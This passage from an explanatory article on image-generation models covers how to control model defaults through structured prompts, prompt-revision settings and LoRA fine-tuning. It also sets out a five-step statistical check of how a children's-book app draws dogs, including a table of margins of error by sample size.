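There is still little evidence that structure itself improves control. *Generating an Image From 1,000 Words* (2025), the paper that introduced FIBO, reports that users can change one factor, such as colour or expression, with little effect on the others, but this is the developers' own assessment. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) argues for structured prompts by showing that adding length to ordinary prompts can stop improving the results. In its test, a version of Qwen-Image generated images from four descriptions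 of the same photograph, each longer than the last, and the longer descriptions brought the images hardly any closer to the original. The paper acknowledges that a test on a single photograph can't establish a general rule.

### Prompt revision and fine-tuning

A filled-in template is of little use if another language model rewrites it. FLUX.2 has a `prompt_upsampling` setting that adds detail automatically, and developers who have already specified the details should turn it off. With OpenAI's models, developers can bypass the language model that revises prompts by calling the image model directly through the Image API. Any revised prompt that comes back is still worth saving.

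Calling the model directly may not remove every hidden decision. GPT-Image-2.6 has a `complexity` setting, high by default, that controls how much the model plans before it draws. OpenAI recommends high complexity when a prompt leaves design decisions open. In its example, a prompt for a football team celebrating a win produced a trophy with a crown at low complexity and one with a laurel wreath at medium. OpenAI shows only one image per setting, so the difference could be due to chance. At either setting, a user who wants a particular trophy has to describe it.

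Developers can also replace the revision step with their own. A cautious version would let a language model fill in only the blank fields, then show the result to the user. For the book, the code would assign the breeds, and the language model would fill in only what each dog is doing.

*Fine-tuning* changes the image model itself, so it requires either downloadable weights or a company that offers the service. A lighter version, usually called LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, which has about 16.8 million weights, the addition is typically two tables of numbers, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. Together they have about 131,000 weights, or 0.8 percent as many as the layer.

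Fine-tuning on example pictures suits attributes that are hard to put into words, such as an illustrator's own watercolour style, and a few dozen pictures are often enough. But the examples also introduce new defaults. If every training picture of a dog shows it on grass, the model will probably learn to draw grass whenever it draws a dog. Mentioning the grass in the captions should help, because captions that leave out a common attribute, such as the colour of bananas, can strengthen it as a default. Developers with access to the model's internals can also steer its activations, but few products offer this.

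### Checking a product's defaults

These tools help only with defaults that somebody has noticed. Suppose a developer wants to know how an app for children's books draws dogs when the user doesn't describe them. The check has five steps:

1. Choose attributes. Breed, coat colour and age are obvious candidates for dogs. If the app also draws owners, their gender and skin tone matter more, because those defaults can be harmful. The developer should write down the possible values before looking at any pictures.
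2. Sample. The images should come from the finished app with its normal settings, with a new seed each time and several ordinary wordings. Each wording needs its own count as well as a combined one, because pooling can hide how repetitive one prompt is, as Rassin and colleagues found.
3. Count. A vision-language model can label the images, but a person should check a sample of its labels and keep a separate category for pictures where the dog is unrecognisable.
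4. Compare. The counts mean little without a reference distribution, such as equal shares of six breeds or the breeds registered in one country. It is best to choose this before seeing the results too.
5. Correct. The developer should change one thing at a time, then repeat the test with new seeds.

The number of images determines how much the check can detect. The table uses a 95 percent confidence level to show the approximate margin of error for a value that appears in about half the images, and the highest plausible true share for a value that never appears.

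| Images | Margin of error near 50% | Highest plausible share if a value never appears |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 points | 14% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 3% |
| 300 | ±6 points | 1% |

Twenty images are enough to show that nearly every dog is a retriever, but not that the app never draws dalmatians. Small improvements are also hard to confirm. If retrievers fall from 60 to 50 percent between two tests of 100 images, chance could easily explain the change, but a fall to 30 percent would be convincing.

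The right fix depends on where the default comes from. If prompt revision adds the breed, the developer should change the revision instructions. If the image model supplies it, a required field or a quota is probably the simplest fix. Lowering the guidance (FLUX.2 flex allows values from 1.5 to 10) may add variety but does not control which breeds appear.

A new model version can undo the correction, so the developer should keep the prompts and counts. OpenAI's guide to moving to GPT-Image-2.6 similarly recommends saving representative prompts and outputs from the old model, running the same prompts on the new one, and comparing the results before changing any settings. OpenAI suggests checking text, layout and details that an edit should preserve, and a developer can also check the share of retrievers.
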